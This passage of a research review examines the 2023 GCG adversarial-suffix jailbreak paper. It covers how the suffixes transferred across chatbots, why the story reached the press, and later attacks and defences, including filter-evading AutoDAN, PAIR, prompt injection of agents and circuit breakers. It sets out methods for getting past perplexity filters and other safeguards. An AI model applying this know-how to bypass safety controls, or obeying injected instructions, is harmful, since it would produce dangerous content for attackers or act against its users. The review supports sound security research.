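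Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, for which the 2023 paper reported rates of 34.5% and 46.9%. This is the only real conflict between the two sets of results, and nobody can now settle it. Zou and colleagues tested a March 2023 version of GPT-4. Before publication, they shared their findings with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and they expected their printed examples to stop working. Meade and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI may have changed its models or added filters since then, so they put little weight on their own results for commercial models. They also used a version of Vicuna released after the 2023 paper, so their suffixes came from a slightly different model.

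The claim of no contradiction therefore holds for the open models that both teams tested and for GPT-3.5, but is undecided for GPT-4. The evidence no longer supports the idea that a suffix made on a couple of small models will usually work on whatever other model an attacker picks.

Meade and colleagues favour preference optimization as the explanation for why some models resisted the suffixes, but it didn't protect GPT-3.5. OpenAI had trained that model with human feedback, and the suffixes still worked on it in both studies. Preference optimization may help, but the resistant open models came from only three families and may have had something else in common, such as more safety training overall.

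### Why were the GPT models easier targets than Claude 2?

Zou and colleagues suspected that using Vicuna to develop the suffixes had raised their success rate on the GPT models. Vicuna's developers had trained LLaMA on conversations between users and ChatGPT, so Vicuna is partly an imitation, or "distilled" copy, of GPT-3.5. With image classifiers, attacks often transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. If the same is true of chatbots, Claude 2's low rate may be due less to the quality of its safeguards than to the lack of a good copy of Claude to attack.

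The 2023 results only partly fit this idea. As expected, the Vicuna suffixes worked on about 34% of requests with each GPT model and on 2.6% with Claude 1. But they also worked on 31.7% with PaLM-2, though that was with eight tries per prompt. The suffix that included Guanaco worked on 37.6% with Claude 1, even though Guanaco is not a copy of Claude. With so few suffixes, some of these differences may be due to chance.

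Zou and colleagues said the best test of the hypothesis would be to make similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and attack those. They did make a suffix on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs, and on average it transferred better to a group of commercial models than suffixes from other sources did. The hypothesis predicts a gain on Claude, but an average over several models does not show whether there was one.

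*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested the idea directly on open models. In each of three pairs of models from different families, the researchers trained one model to copy the other, using the other's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. In every pair, this training made jailbreaks that worked on the copy more likely to work on the model it copied. This held for both a fixed collection of known jailbreaks and GCG suffixes made on the copy. The copies were never trained on the other model's responses to harmful requests, so they can't simply have learned its particular gaps in refusal training.

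Angell and colleagues think the cause is that the two models represent text internally in similar ways. To measure this, they gave pairs of models 10,000 harmless prompts and checked how often both models placed the same prompts close together. In one pair, the copying raised this overlap from 0.28 to 0.42, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. They also compared 20 open models with one another, using 10,329 jailbreak prompts. Highly similar models always shared many of their weaknesses, while dissimilar models only sometimes did, so similarity seems sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

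One result from Meade and colleagues is evidence against this. They trained an imitation of Llama-2-7B-Chat from the same base model, using the chat model's replies. The imitation gave harmful replies to only 0.2% of plain requests on average, but GCG broke it within a few steps. When the researchers tried suffixes from 21 sources, including this imitation, on the real Llama-2-7B-Chat, almost none worked. A close copy is evidently not enough for suffixes to transfer if the original is hard to jailbreak. The two findings are compatible if copying multiplies the existing chance of transfer, because a chance that starts near zero would still be small.

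The link between similarity and transfer also seems to depend on whether the models belong to the same family. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defence, first measured how well GCG suffixes transferred among undefended models. Similarity correlated very strongly with transfer within a family (0.91) but slightly negatively between families (−0.34). The paper used a different measure of similarity from Angell and colleagues and tested only GCG suffixes, and either choice could explain why their results differ. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 belong to different families, so the correlation within families is weak evidence about transfer between them.

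In the same measurements, suffixes still transferred between some open models. Wertheizer and colleagues made suffixes on 20 models, and these succeeded 36% of the time on Mistral-7B, the weakest of their five targets. The rate on Mistral fell to 11.8% with requests from *HarmBench* and suffixes from only five models.

Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. Ball and colleagues, who had found that the strongest suffixes push a model's internal state away from refusal, also compared two small models from different companies. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. This suggests that success depends on how strong the suffix is and how easy the target is to jailbreak, as well as how alike the models are.

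There is good experimental evidence for the distillation hypothesis as a general mechanism, and it remains a plausible explanation for the high success rates on GPT-3.5. Nobody has shown that it explains the gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Claude 2 may also have been harder to jailbreak with suffixes of this kind, whatever model they came from.

### How later commercial models fared

In September 2026, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* compared attacks, including GCG suffixes, on older and newer commercial models. On a single try, the suffixes worked on 98.3% of requests with GPT-3.5, 12.7% with GPT-4o and 1.3% with Claude Sonnet 4. Repeated tries hardly changed these rates. GPT-3.5 was still highly vulnerable three years after the original paper, while Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, was about as resistant as Claude 2 had been.

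Although Claude resisted transferred suffixes, another method in the same comparison, which the paper labels "adaptive", succeeded on 44% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 when allowed repeated tries. A low success rate for transferred suffixes therefore doesn't mean that a chatbot is hard to jailbreak by other means.

The exact percentages are not very reliable, because they vary so much between studies. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) found that GCG suffixes worked on 17.0% of requests with GPT-4 and 15.5% with GPT-3.5, about a sixth of the GPT-3.5 rate in the 2026 comparison. The suffixes were weak to begin with, since they worked on only 9.0% of requests with Llama 2, the model used to create them. The paper describes 17.0% as substantial transfer. That may be too generous, because in 2023 GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of a different set of requests without any suffix.

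Grading adds to the uncertainty. Angell and colleagues found that lenient judges inflate estimates of transfer, and Tan and colleagues found the same for direct attacks. Comparisons between models are more reliable within one study than across studies, and in the 2026 comparison the suffixes worked far less often on the newer models than on GPT-3.5.

The most detailed recent test of transfer concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested AI agents in simulated offices, banks and travel services. An agent might be looking up a calendar entry when it meets a planted instruction to send someone an email. Hofer and colleagues used GCG to find strings of tokens to put before and after the planted instruction. They counted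 a success only if the agent carried out the instruction, which they could check from the simulation's state without relying on a judge.

The researchers made the strings using Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and tried them unchanged on seven other models. Some strings targeted one known task, and others had to work across many. The paper calls the second kind "universal", which is closer to the 2023 paper's meaning than to Meade and colleagues'.

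| Model | Strings made for one task | Strings made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, with extended reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The rates for Qwen3-4B are high because Hofer and colleagues tested transfer only with strings that had already worked on that model. Over the full set of tasks, GCG succeeded on it about 24% of the time. Testing only successful strings also makes the low rates on other companies' models more striking.

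Size alone doesn't explain the drop. The largest Qwen model has nearly 60 times as many weights as the source model, and the strings still worked on it about a quarter of the time. They failed on other companies' models, with the partial exception of Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the jailbreak studies, it also made a large difference whether the models were related. This suggests that strings found by GCG tend to exploit quirks that related models share.

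These percentages do not apply to jailbreaks. A jailbreak has to overcome refusal training, whereas sending an email is harmless in itself, and the agent has to recognize that the instruction came from the wrong source. A company could train a model to resist one kind of attack well and the other badly. The injection test is also stricter in one respect, since the agent must take the action the attacker wants with the right details, while a jailbreak can count as a success as soon as the model starts to comply.

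GPT-5 may also have resisted injected instructions in general, not only those transferred from another model. Hofer and colleagues tried a second method, in which one language model writes persuasive instructions and revises them after seeing how the target responds. It worked about 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B but under 5% on GPT-5, even though it was run directly against GPT-5. The under-2% figure for GCG therefore reflects a difficult target as well as poor transfer. The experiment also used a single small source model, whereas Zou and colleagues had trained their suffixes on two or four models at once to help them transfer.

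## How did the paper reach national newspapers without a frontier lab behind it?

Cade Metz (2023) wrote about the suffix paper in the New York Times on the day it came out, 27 July 2023, and other outlets followed over the next week or so. The paper had four authors at the time, none of whom worked for a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable models. Metz almost certainly knew about the paper before its release, which explains how the Times could publish the same day. It is harder to establish why editors wanted the story, but the most likely reasons are that the attack worked on ChatGPT and that the researchers could say nobody knew how to stop it.

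### The first three weeks

Jailbreaks were already news by then. In April, Rachel Metz (2023) had written for Bloomberg about people who treated ChatGPT's restrictions as a game to beat (*Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*). (The two Metzes are different reporters.) In May, O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several other companies had agreed to provide their models for testing (*White House is working with hackers to ‘jailbreak’ ChatGPT’s safeguards*).

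Zou and colleagues warned the companies behind the chatbots earlier in the week of the release. That Thursday, they released the paper, their code and a website showing saved GPT-3.5 Turbo replies to several requests, with and without a suffix. They chose examples they judged vague or indirect enough to do little harm. Metz reported that they had held back some suffixes to limit misuse, but that can't have achieved much, since anyone with the code and a suitable computer could make more. The researchers defended publishing everything else, arguing that any dedicated team would have found the method anyway.

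Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, tried one of the published suffixes on ChatGPT that day. He said it worked exactly as *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models* described.

The Times printed Metz's article on Friday 28 July under the headline "Researchers Find A.I. Is Easy to Jailbreak". A licensed reprint on Carnegie Mellon's website includes the continuation on page B3, marked "From First Business Page". The article therefore began on the front page of the Business section, and calling it a front-page story without naming the section is misleading. The organizations with the most reason to promote the coverage do not call it front-page news. In *AISN #28* (2023), its review of the year, the Center for AI Safety says only that the Times "covered" the attack, and uses the label "Front Page" for a different item, its May statement on the risk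 of human extinction. Gray Swan, the security company that Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson later founded, also claims only coverage in the Times on its page *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

Other outlets picked up the story that Friday. Business Insider took the phrase "virtually unlimited" from the paper's website for its headline, *AI researchers say they've found 'virtually unlimited' ways to bypass Bard* (2023). The same phrase appeared that day in the headline of Rowe's article for the technology site Tech.co, *"Virtually Unlimited" Ways to Dodge AI Safety Guardrails* (2023).

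On Monday 31 July, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the discovery "obviously a big deal" on his blog. Schneier (2023), in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, doubted that anyone would ever fully secure language models against such attacks. (He used "prompt injection" for what most researchers would call a jailbreak.) One of his readers passed on a detail from The Register, a technology site that had covered the paper on release day. A Google researcher had told the site that Bard did not reproduce the paper's examples, and Zico Kolter, a co-author, had conceded that "there is some randomness involved". His answer is consistent with the paper's own test, in which the model behind Bard had eight tries at each prompt.

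Will Knight's article for WIRED was out by 2 August, when Bjarnason (2023), a web developer in Iceland, linked to it in *A New Attack Impacts ChatGPT*. WIRED's full headline added "and No One Knows How to Stop It". Fast Company Middle East credits Knight with the first report on the vulnerability, but the Times had run a story on the day of the release. Popular Science's *Researchers found a command that could ‘jailbreak’ chatbots like Bard and GPT* also appeared in the week after the release. Schneier kept adding links to his post as more articles came out, the last on 14 August.

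The story also spread beyond the American general press. Deccan Herald reprinted Metz's article for Indian readers as *Researchers poke holes in safety controls of ChatGPT and other chatbots*. In Australia, Information Age covered the paper for members of the country's computing society in *ChatGPT help me make a bomb*, though by then the best-known example suffix had stopped working on ChatGPT and Bard. SC Magazine covered it for security professionals in *Researchers find universal jailbreak prompts for multiple AI chat models*, and TechTarget did so for corporate technology buyers in *Researchers bust ChatGPT guardrails, question gen AI safety*.

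### Four authors, then six

The version of the paper that made the news had four authors, none of them at a frontier lab: Andy Zou, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon who was also affiliated with the Center for AI Safety; Zifan Wang, a Carnegie Mellon graduate at the Center for AI Safety; and two Carnegie Mellon professors, Kolter and Matt Fredrikson. Metz and the university's press release both list these four. Kolter also had a post at the Bosch Center for AI, part of a German engineering company, which is why some articles name Bosch. The current version of the paper lists six authors, two of them at Google DeepMind, which can give the impression that a frontier lab helped to launch it.

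Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind joined the author list in a December 2023 revision, and the website now names them too. The July acknowledgments already list both for discussions and comments on drafts, and both had worked on the June test in which older search methods mostly failed against Vicuna. The paper therefore had some expert help from people at a frontier lab, but the July version listed no lab among the authors' affiliations, and no reporter could have presented it as Google's work.

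The paper's funding came from outside the frontier labs. The Center for AI Safety supplied much of the computing power, and the researchers had grants from the National Science Foundation and American military research agencies, including DARPA.

### What the coverage claimed

Metz wrote that the researchers had shown how "anyone" could get harmful material out of "any of the leading chatbots". His article gives no success rates, so readers could not tell that the suffixes failed on most requests to GPT-4 and nearly all requests to Claude 2. One photo caption went further and credited the team with getting round the safety measures on all major chatbot platforms.

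The meaning of "unlimited" changed from one article to the next. On their website, Zou and colleagues say that automation allows "a virtually unlimited number" of attacks, which fairly describes a program that can be run repeatedly. The Business Insider headline referred to virtually unlimited ways to bypass Bard and ChatGPT, while the Times and TechTarget described the harmful content itself as nearly unlimited. The paper doesn't measure either quantity. The researchers tried only four suffixes on commercial chatbots, so they couldn't know what share of an endless supply would work on ChatGPT.

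The exaggeration began with the paper and its publicity, not with journalists. The caption to the paper's first figure describes a single prompt that "consistently circumvents the alignment" of ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and Llama 2, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own table. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, made stronger claims in its *AI Safety Newsletter #17*, written for readers with no technical background. It called companies' safety controls "almost useless" against the attack and claimed that the suffixes "cause any model's safety controls to fail". The same organisation gave the success rate on GPT-4 as 47% in a newsletter for machine-learning researchers, so it evidently had the number but left it out of the version for the public.

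Both newsletters also wrongly said that the researchers used Meta's Llama 2 to make the attacks that worked on other companies' chatbots. The suffixes in the transfer test came from Vicuna and Guanaco. The error matters because the general newsletter built an argument on it, calling the attack "another risk enabled by Meta's open source model" and criticising Meta for letting anyone download Llama 2. Vicuna and Guanaco did descend from a Meta model, but it was the first LLaMA, whose weights had leaked online months earlier. The newsletter's broader point about open models still holds, because the search for suffixes needs a model whose weights the attacker can inspect, but its case against releasing Llama 2 in particular does not.

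In his post of 31 July, Schneier worried that people would use the paper as an argument against open models. He called that "a terrible argument", since researchers learn to protect closed systems by studying open ones. Metz set out both sides of the dispute over open models and predicted that the paper would make it more contentious.

Bomb-making was the standard example, and here too the coverage claimed more than the evidence supported. Metz wrote that a chatbot given the suffix would "instantly provide a detailed tutorial", but a reply could count as a success in the researchers' test and still be wrong. Several people who commented on Schneier's post thought the fuss was overdone because libraries already hold such information, and one added that a chatbot's recipe might well produce a dud.

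In Carnegie Mellon University's press release, *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Fredrikson said that the direct harm from a chatbot producing objectionable text "may not be especially severe", but he was concerned about similar attacks on AI systems that act without human supervision. That concern also appears in the paper and on its website, but not in the Times article. TechTarget quoted it, along with a more immediate business concern from Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner. She told the site that companies do not much care whether their employees can find out how to make a bomb, but that the paper showed them that "the guardrails can always be broken".

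Some of the coverage was better. The Register's article, which Schneier quoted in an update, gave success rates for four commercial models, including the very low rate for Claude 2. It took them from the paper's prose, which gives a different figure for GPT-4 than the table does. Metz also correctly reported two points that mattered more than any percentage: the companies could block the particular suffixes they had seen, and nobody had a method for blocking all of them.

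### Why did the Times have it on the first day?

Metz's article ran the day the paper was released, with comments from two outside experts, statements from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and portraits of all four authors by three different photographers. He could hardly have arranged all that within hours of finding the paper online, so the researchers, or someone working with them, presumably briefed him in advance. It is not clear who approached whom.

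Twenty articles are weaker evidence of wide interest if the first one prompted most of the others. Tech.co's headline echoed Business Insider's on the same day, and the Deccan Herald reprinted the Times article. The Register and WIRED look more independent, because both had their own comments from Kolter and The Register also published on the first day. But much of the paper's fame may be due to one reporter and his editors, who decided it deserved a prominent place in the Business section.

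Carnegie Mellon's press release probably helped the paper get coverage in the trade and science press, which often works from press releases. There is no evidence that it prompted the Times story, and very few university press releases lead to coverage in the Times, so the release cannot explain much by itself.

Unlike most small nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety had recently succeeded in getting the world's attention. On 30 May it had released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’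 Industry Leaders Warn*, reported in the Times that more than 350 people working in AI had signed. This story did reach the newspaper's front page. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded to the statement, reporters asked the White House press secretary about it, and the president of the European Commission later quoted it in full in a major speech.

By July, then, anyone reporting on AI for a national newspaper would have recognised the nonprofit's name. The center counted over 50 "major media engagements" in 2023, not including coverage of the statement, so its staff were used to dealing with journalists. But Metz did not mention the extinction statement, and said only that the Center for AI Safety was in San Francisco. Popular Science and Discover Magazine's *Adversarial Attack Makes ChatGPT Produce Objectionable Content* introduced the research as coming from Carnegie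 Mellon. The nonprofit's fame may have helped behind the scenes, for example by getting an email answered, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

The center also owed part of its fame to the frontier labs. It was a little-known nonprofit when it released its one-sentence statement about extinction, which became front-page news in large part because the heads of the leading AI companies had signed it. To the extent that the statement helped the suffix paper get press coverage, the labs had unintentionally contributed.

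### What made it a good story?

The attack worked on products that people had heard of. The Times, WIRED, Business Insider, Popular Science, Discover, TechTarget and Information Age all mentioned ChatGPT or GPT in their headlines, and none of those headlines mentioned Vicuna. The attack's success on ChatGPT was partly luck. According to Carnegie Mellon's press release, the researchers had not set out to attack commercial chatbots. They had broken an open Meta model and were discussing the result when Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT, and to their surprise it worked. If it had failed, they would still have had a better search algorithm and very high success rates on Vicuna, but those results probably would not have reached national newspapers.

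The same method also worked, to very different degrees, on chatbots from competing companies. Because it got answers out of OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models, it suggested a problem with how the whole industry builds safeguards rather than a mistake by one company. Metz quoted Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who also worked for Google, making a similar point. Jha called the paper "a game changer" that could force the industry to rethink its guardrails. The list of affected models was more impressive than the success rates, since the attack worked on Claude 2 only 2% of the time.

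Reporters had written about jailbreaks before, but those stories usually ended with the company fixing the problem. This time Kolter told the Times that "there is no obvious solution", and he could point to almost ten years of failed attempts to protect image classifiers against similar attacks. WIRED put the lack of a solution in its headline, and Schneier made it the centre of his post. It was also the best-supported claim in the coverage at the time, because no published defence had stopped such attacks on chatbots and the failures with image classifiers gave little reason to expect one soon.

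It probably helped that people could check the result for themselves. Wang emphasized this in his slides, where he and his colleagues present the method as two steps, with no third: attack an open model, then copy the result into a public chatbot. A suffix is also short enough to print. The same line of gibberish appeared in the Times, on Schneier's and Willison's blogs, in Fast Company Middle East and in Information Age. A reader could copy it in a few seconds, which is not true of an adversarial photograph.

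However, Willison's test is the only one of these that clearly worked. Google's researcher could not get the examples to work on Bard, the companies soon blocked the published string, and Metz does not describe trying it himself. Being testable probably made programmers and security people take the claim seriously, which matters somewhat to the specialist press. But hand-written jailbreaks were just as easy to test, and people had been sharing them for months, so testability doesn't distinguish this paper from them.

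The timing was also good. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, and three days later seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. In the week of the paper's release, Anthropic's chief executive testified to the Senate about AI, and four companies, including OpenAI and Google, announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety. Metz used Meta's decision to give away its technology as background near the top of his article, so the Llama 2 release clearly shaped his story. He did not mention the White House commitments. Those commitments may have made editors more interested in AI safety that month, but events in most other months of 2023 could have done the same, and the White House had been interested in jailbreaks since at least May.

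### Two papers that make a useful comparison

These explanations all fit the suffix paper, but they were thought up to fit it, so a better test is to compare it with similar papers from the same summer. Two obvious candidates are the June study by Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, and *Jailbroken*, which Wei and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released early in July. Neither seems to have attracted nearly as much press.

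| | Carlini and colleagues (June) | Wei and colleagues (July) | Zou and colleagues (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | Mostly a frontier lab | University | University, nonprofit, Bosch |
| Famous chatbots attacked | None | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude, Bard's model |
| How they made the attacks | Automatic search | Mostly by hand | Automatic search |
| Main results | 8% at best on Vicuna with text; every attempt succeeded with altered images | 96% on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude with three attacks | 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2 with four suffixes |

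The June paper had the lab affiliation but little else a newspaper could use. Few readers would have known the models it targeted, and its warning that the text attacks had failed only because they were weak would have been hard to put in a headline.

*Jailbroken* is harder to explain. Wei and colleagues attacked chatbots from two rival companies, and their results, taken at face value, were much better than those of the suffixes. The two tests used different requests, versions of Claude and grading, but those differences probably don't explain the whole gap between 99% and 2%. So famous targets, competing companies and high success rates were not enough to put a jailbreak paper in the national news that month.

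The suffix paper differed from *Jailbroken* mainly in its automation, which made it look hopeless for companies to block jailbreaks one by one. Its strings also looked like gibberish, and defeating ChatGPT with gibberish was a more surprising story than people tricking it, which the press had been covering since the spring.

The papers also differed in publicity. Zou and colleagues had a Times reporter with the story ready on the first day, a website made for people who would never read the paper, and a nonprofit with a newsletter and press contacts. Two comparisons are too few to separate the effect of this publicity from the effect of the automation. Without it, a paper with the same results might have spread only among researchers, and *Jailbroken* might have made the Business section if a reporter had been briefed in advance.

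The case shows that a safety paper can become national news without a frontier lab's name on it, but not that affiliation makes no difference. Frontier labs have press offices, large audiences for their announcements and reporters assigned to cover them, all of which could plausibly raise the attention that an average paper receives. Measuring that effect would require comparing many papers with similar findings, some from labs and some not, and accounting for whether each reported an attack on a famous product. Comparing the June paper with the July one isn't enough, because they differed in too many other ways.

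The suffix paper also benefited somewhat from the authority of frontier labs, although it had no lab among its authors. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all gave Metz statements for his article, and in what he quoted, none of the companies disputed that the attack worked.

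## What research followed, and what did it achieve?

Automatic adversarial attacks on large language models (LLMs) existed before the suffix paper. In 2019 Wallace and colleagues used a search program to find strings that made GPT-2 produce racist text, and by March 2023 Jones and colleagues had automated the search for toxic prompts. Carlini and colleagues tried automatic attacks on a chatbot with refusal training a month before the paper came out. The Center for AI Safety's review of 2023 is therefore wrong, if taken literally, that the paper "created the field of automatic adversarial attacks for LLMs". Gray Swan, which three of the paper's authors later founded, makes the narrower claim that GCG was the "first-ever automated jailbreaking method". It also credits the paper with "renewed" interest in adversarial attacks, acknowledging that the field already existed.

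The paper's main contribution was GCG, an automatic search that worked on chatbots with refusal training. Older methods had mostly failed on Vicuna in June 2023, and GCG nearly always succeeded on it in July. The two tests defined success differently, however. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, call GCG the first adversarial attack to jailbreak language models, and Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, credit it with making this kind of search practical. Other researchers quickly built on it. *Claudini* (2026), a study of AI agents that design attacks, counts more than 30 methods derived from it.

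### Filters for gibberish, and attacks that read like English

GCG's suffixes look so unlike ordinary writing that an obvious defence is to reject text nobody would write. Two groups of researchers had proposed this by September 2023. The filter runs a language model over the prompt and calculates its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n)])

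Here n is the number of tokens, and each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. The filter flags any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

Zhu and colleagues built a filter of this kind with Vicuna-13B. They measured the perplexity of more than 20,000 ordinary user prompts, found a median of 126, and set the threshold at 884. On Vicuna-7B, the filter cut the success rate of GCG's shared suffixes from 96.4% to zero. However, it also flagged 10% of the ordinary prompts. Zhu and colleagues suggest sending flagged prompts for further checks, such as human review, instead of blocking them.

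They then designed an attack, also called AutoDAN, to get past the filter. GCG repeatedly revises a string of fixed length, whereas AutoDAN generates text from left to right. It chooses each token by balancing how much the token helps the attack against how naturally it follows the text so far. The table compares shared suffixes on Vicuna-7B, using requests that were not used in the search.

| Attack | Perplexity of the suffix | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
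|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96.4% | 0% |
| GCG with a penalty for improbable text | 1,143 | 86.9% | 21.1% |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0% | 88.0% |

AutoDAN's suffixes were more predictable than most of what real users write, so a filter that blocks unpredictable text could not separate the two at any threshold. To bring AutoDAN's success rate below 60%, the filter would have had to flag over 90% of ordinary prompts.

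Many of the readable suffixes resembled jailbreaks that people had written, such as those that set a request in a fictional world, although the search used no examples of them. The readable suffixes also transferred better than GCG's when the attacker used only one source model. Zhu and colleagues made suffixes on Vicuna-7B and tried them on OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft, with Microsoft's content filters running. AutoDAN succeeded on 58.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 28.9% to GPT-4, compared with 12.8% and zero for GCG.

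### Using one chatbot to attack another

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, an attack that uses no gradients. One language model writes a jailbreak in plain language and sends it to the target, and a separate judge decides whether the reply counts as a success. If it does not, the reply goes back to the attacking model, which tries again, for up to 90 attempts per request in total. PAIR needs only black-box access, so it can attack a commercial chatbot directly.

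On Vicuna-13B, PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 harmful requests, averaging ten queries per success. GCG succeeded on 56%, using about 256,000 queries per request. These numbers exaggerate the difference in effort, because Chao and colleagues gave GCG a fixed budget instead of counting the queries it needed to succeed, and GCG's queries go to the attacker's own copy of the model. Even so, a successful PAIR attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds on average and cost less than three cents.

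PAIR also succeeded on 48% of requests to GPT-4 and 73% of those to Google's Gemini Pro. It rarely worked on Llama 2 (4%) or Claude Instant (3%), and never on Claude 2.1. GCG succeeded on only 2% of requests to Llama 2, far below the rates in other studies. Chao and colleagues kept Llama 2's default safety instructions and judged success cautiously, either of which may have lowered the figure.

They also tested how well attacks made on Vicuna transferred. GCG's suffixes worked slightly more often than PAIR's prompts on GPT-3.5 (57% against 52%) but much less often on a January 2024 version of GPT-4 (4% against 27%). Meade and colleagues had found the same pattern for GCG.

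### Speeding up the search

Other researchers kept GCG's basic design and tried to make it more efficient. Li and colleagues checked how well the gradient predicts the effect of swapping tokens. Among the shortlisted tokens, the agreement between the predicted and true rankings was only 0.044, where 1 means perfect agreement. GCG therefore relies heavily on testing many candidates. Li and colleagues also found that about 6% of those tests repeated suffixes the program had already tried.

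Faster-GCG, a later version of GCG, is much faster but only slightly more successful. It ranks candidates more accurately and doesn't repeat tests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it matched GCG's success rate with an eighth of the tests, which cut the time per request from 49 minutes to 7. With the full budget of tests, Faster-GCG succeeded 67.2% of the time and GCG 65.5%. With the smaller budget, Faster-GCG averaged 69.5% across five open models and GCG 65.8%.

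### Shared tests

Researchers were testing attacks with different requests, models and graders, so it was hard to tell whether a new attack was better than an old one. *HarmBench*, released in February 2024, tried to fix this by running 18 attack methods on 33 models under the same conditions. It was designed to cover many kinds of harm and grade replies reliably. Its 510 harmful tasks include some that give the model background material and some that involve images. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports that HarmBench's grading model agrees with people about as often as GPT-4 does.

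*JailbreakBench* (2024) is smaller, with 100 requests spread evenly over ten categories. It mainly adds an archive of the prompts each attack produced, so other researchers can check a result without repeating the search. It also has a public leaderboard and accepts any type of attack or defence.

Neither project could settle what counts as a jailbreak. Chao and colleagues asked three experts to label 100 replies, then compared six automatic graders with the experts' majority view. The 2023 paper's method, which checks replies for set phrases, wrongly counted 23% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks. Llama Guard wrongly flagged only 7% but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard anyway, partly because they preferred to understate how often attacks succeed and partly because anyone can download it and repeat the test.

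Small faults in a grader can produce large false differences between models. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) first graded replies by searching for refusal phrases. By that measure, hand-written attacks succeeded 40.8% of the time on a small Llama 3.1 model and 16.8% on its predecessor. But the grader recognised only straight apostrophes, and Llama 3.1 had written dozens of its refusals with curly ones. When a language model graded the replies instead, the rates were 18.4% and 17.2%.

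### Changing the input or retraining the model

GCG tunes a suffix token by token, so small changes to the text often break it. Robey and colleagues used this weakness in SmoothLLM, a defence they proposed in October 2023. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each copy at random, and runs the chatbot on all of them. If the chatbot refuses most copies, the user gets a refusal. Robey and colleagues reported that this cut GCG's success rate to below 1% on several chatbots. However, the chatbot has to run once for every copy, and the random changes can spoil its answers to harmless prompts.

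*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) groups SmoothLLM with perplexity filters because both depend on the unnatural text of the first automatic attacks. A fluent jailbreak can survive a few misspellings, just as a person can still read a sentence with typos.

Other researchers retrained the model itself. *HarmBench* introduced a method that builds strong automatic attacks into refusal training, and reported better resistance to GCG than any earlier defence had achieved. In 2024, Zou and others proposed circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts the internal patterns leading to harmful output rather than teaching the model to refuse certain requests. The aim is that the model cannot continue a harmful answer even if it has begun one. In principle, this should work whatever the prompt, which makes it well suited to an attack that can produce endless new prompts.

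Circuit breakers sharply reduced GCG's success in the original tests, with little effect on the models' ordinary abilities. The main drawback is the extra training, which only someone with the model's weights can do, but the chatbot does not have to run several times for each prompt. According to Derya and Sunar, Schwinn and Geisler later broke both of the released models every time, after making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. That attack alters embeddings directly, so it requires the weights and has no equivalent that a user could type. The study therefore did not establish whether the defence would hold against text alone.

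### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including circuit breakers. Nasr, by then at OpenAI, and Carlini, by then at Anthropic, had also co-written the suffix paper. Their co-authors on the new paper included researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The team adapted its attacks to each defence and used a great deal of computation. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the designers of most of them had reported success rates near zero. Against circuit breakers, the attacks succeeded on 100% of *HarmBench* requests.

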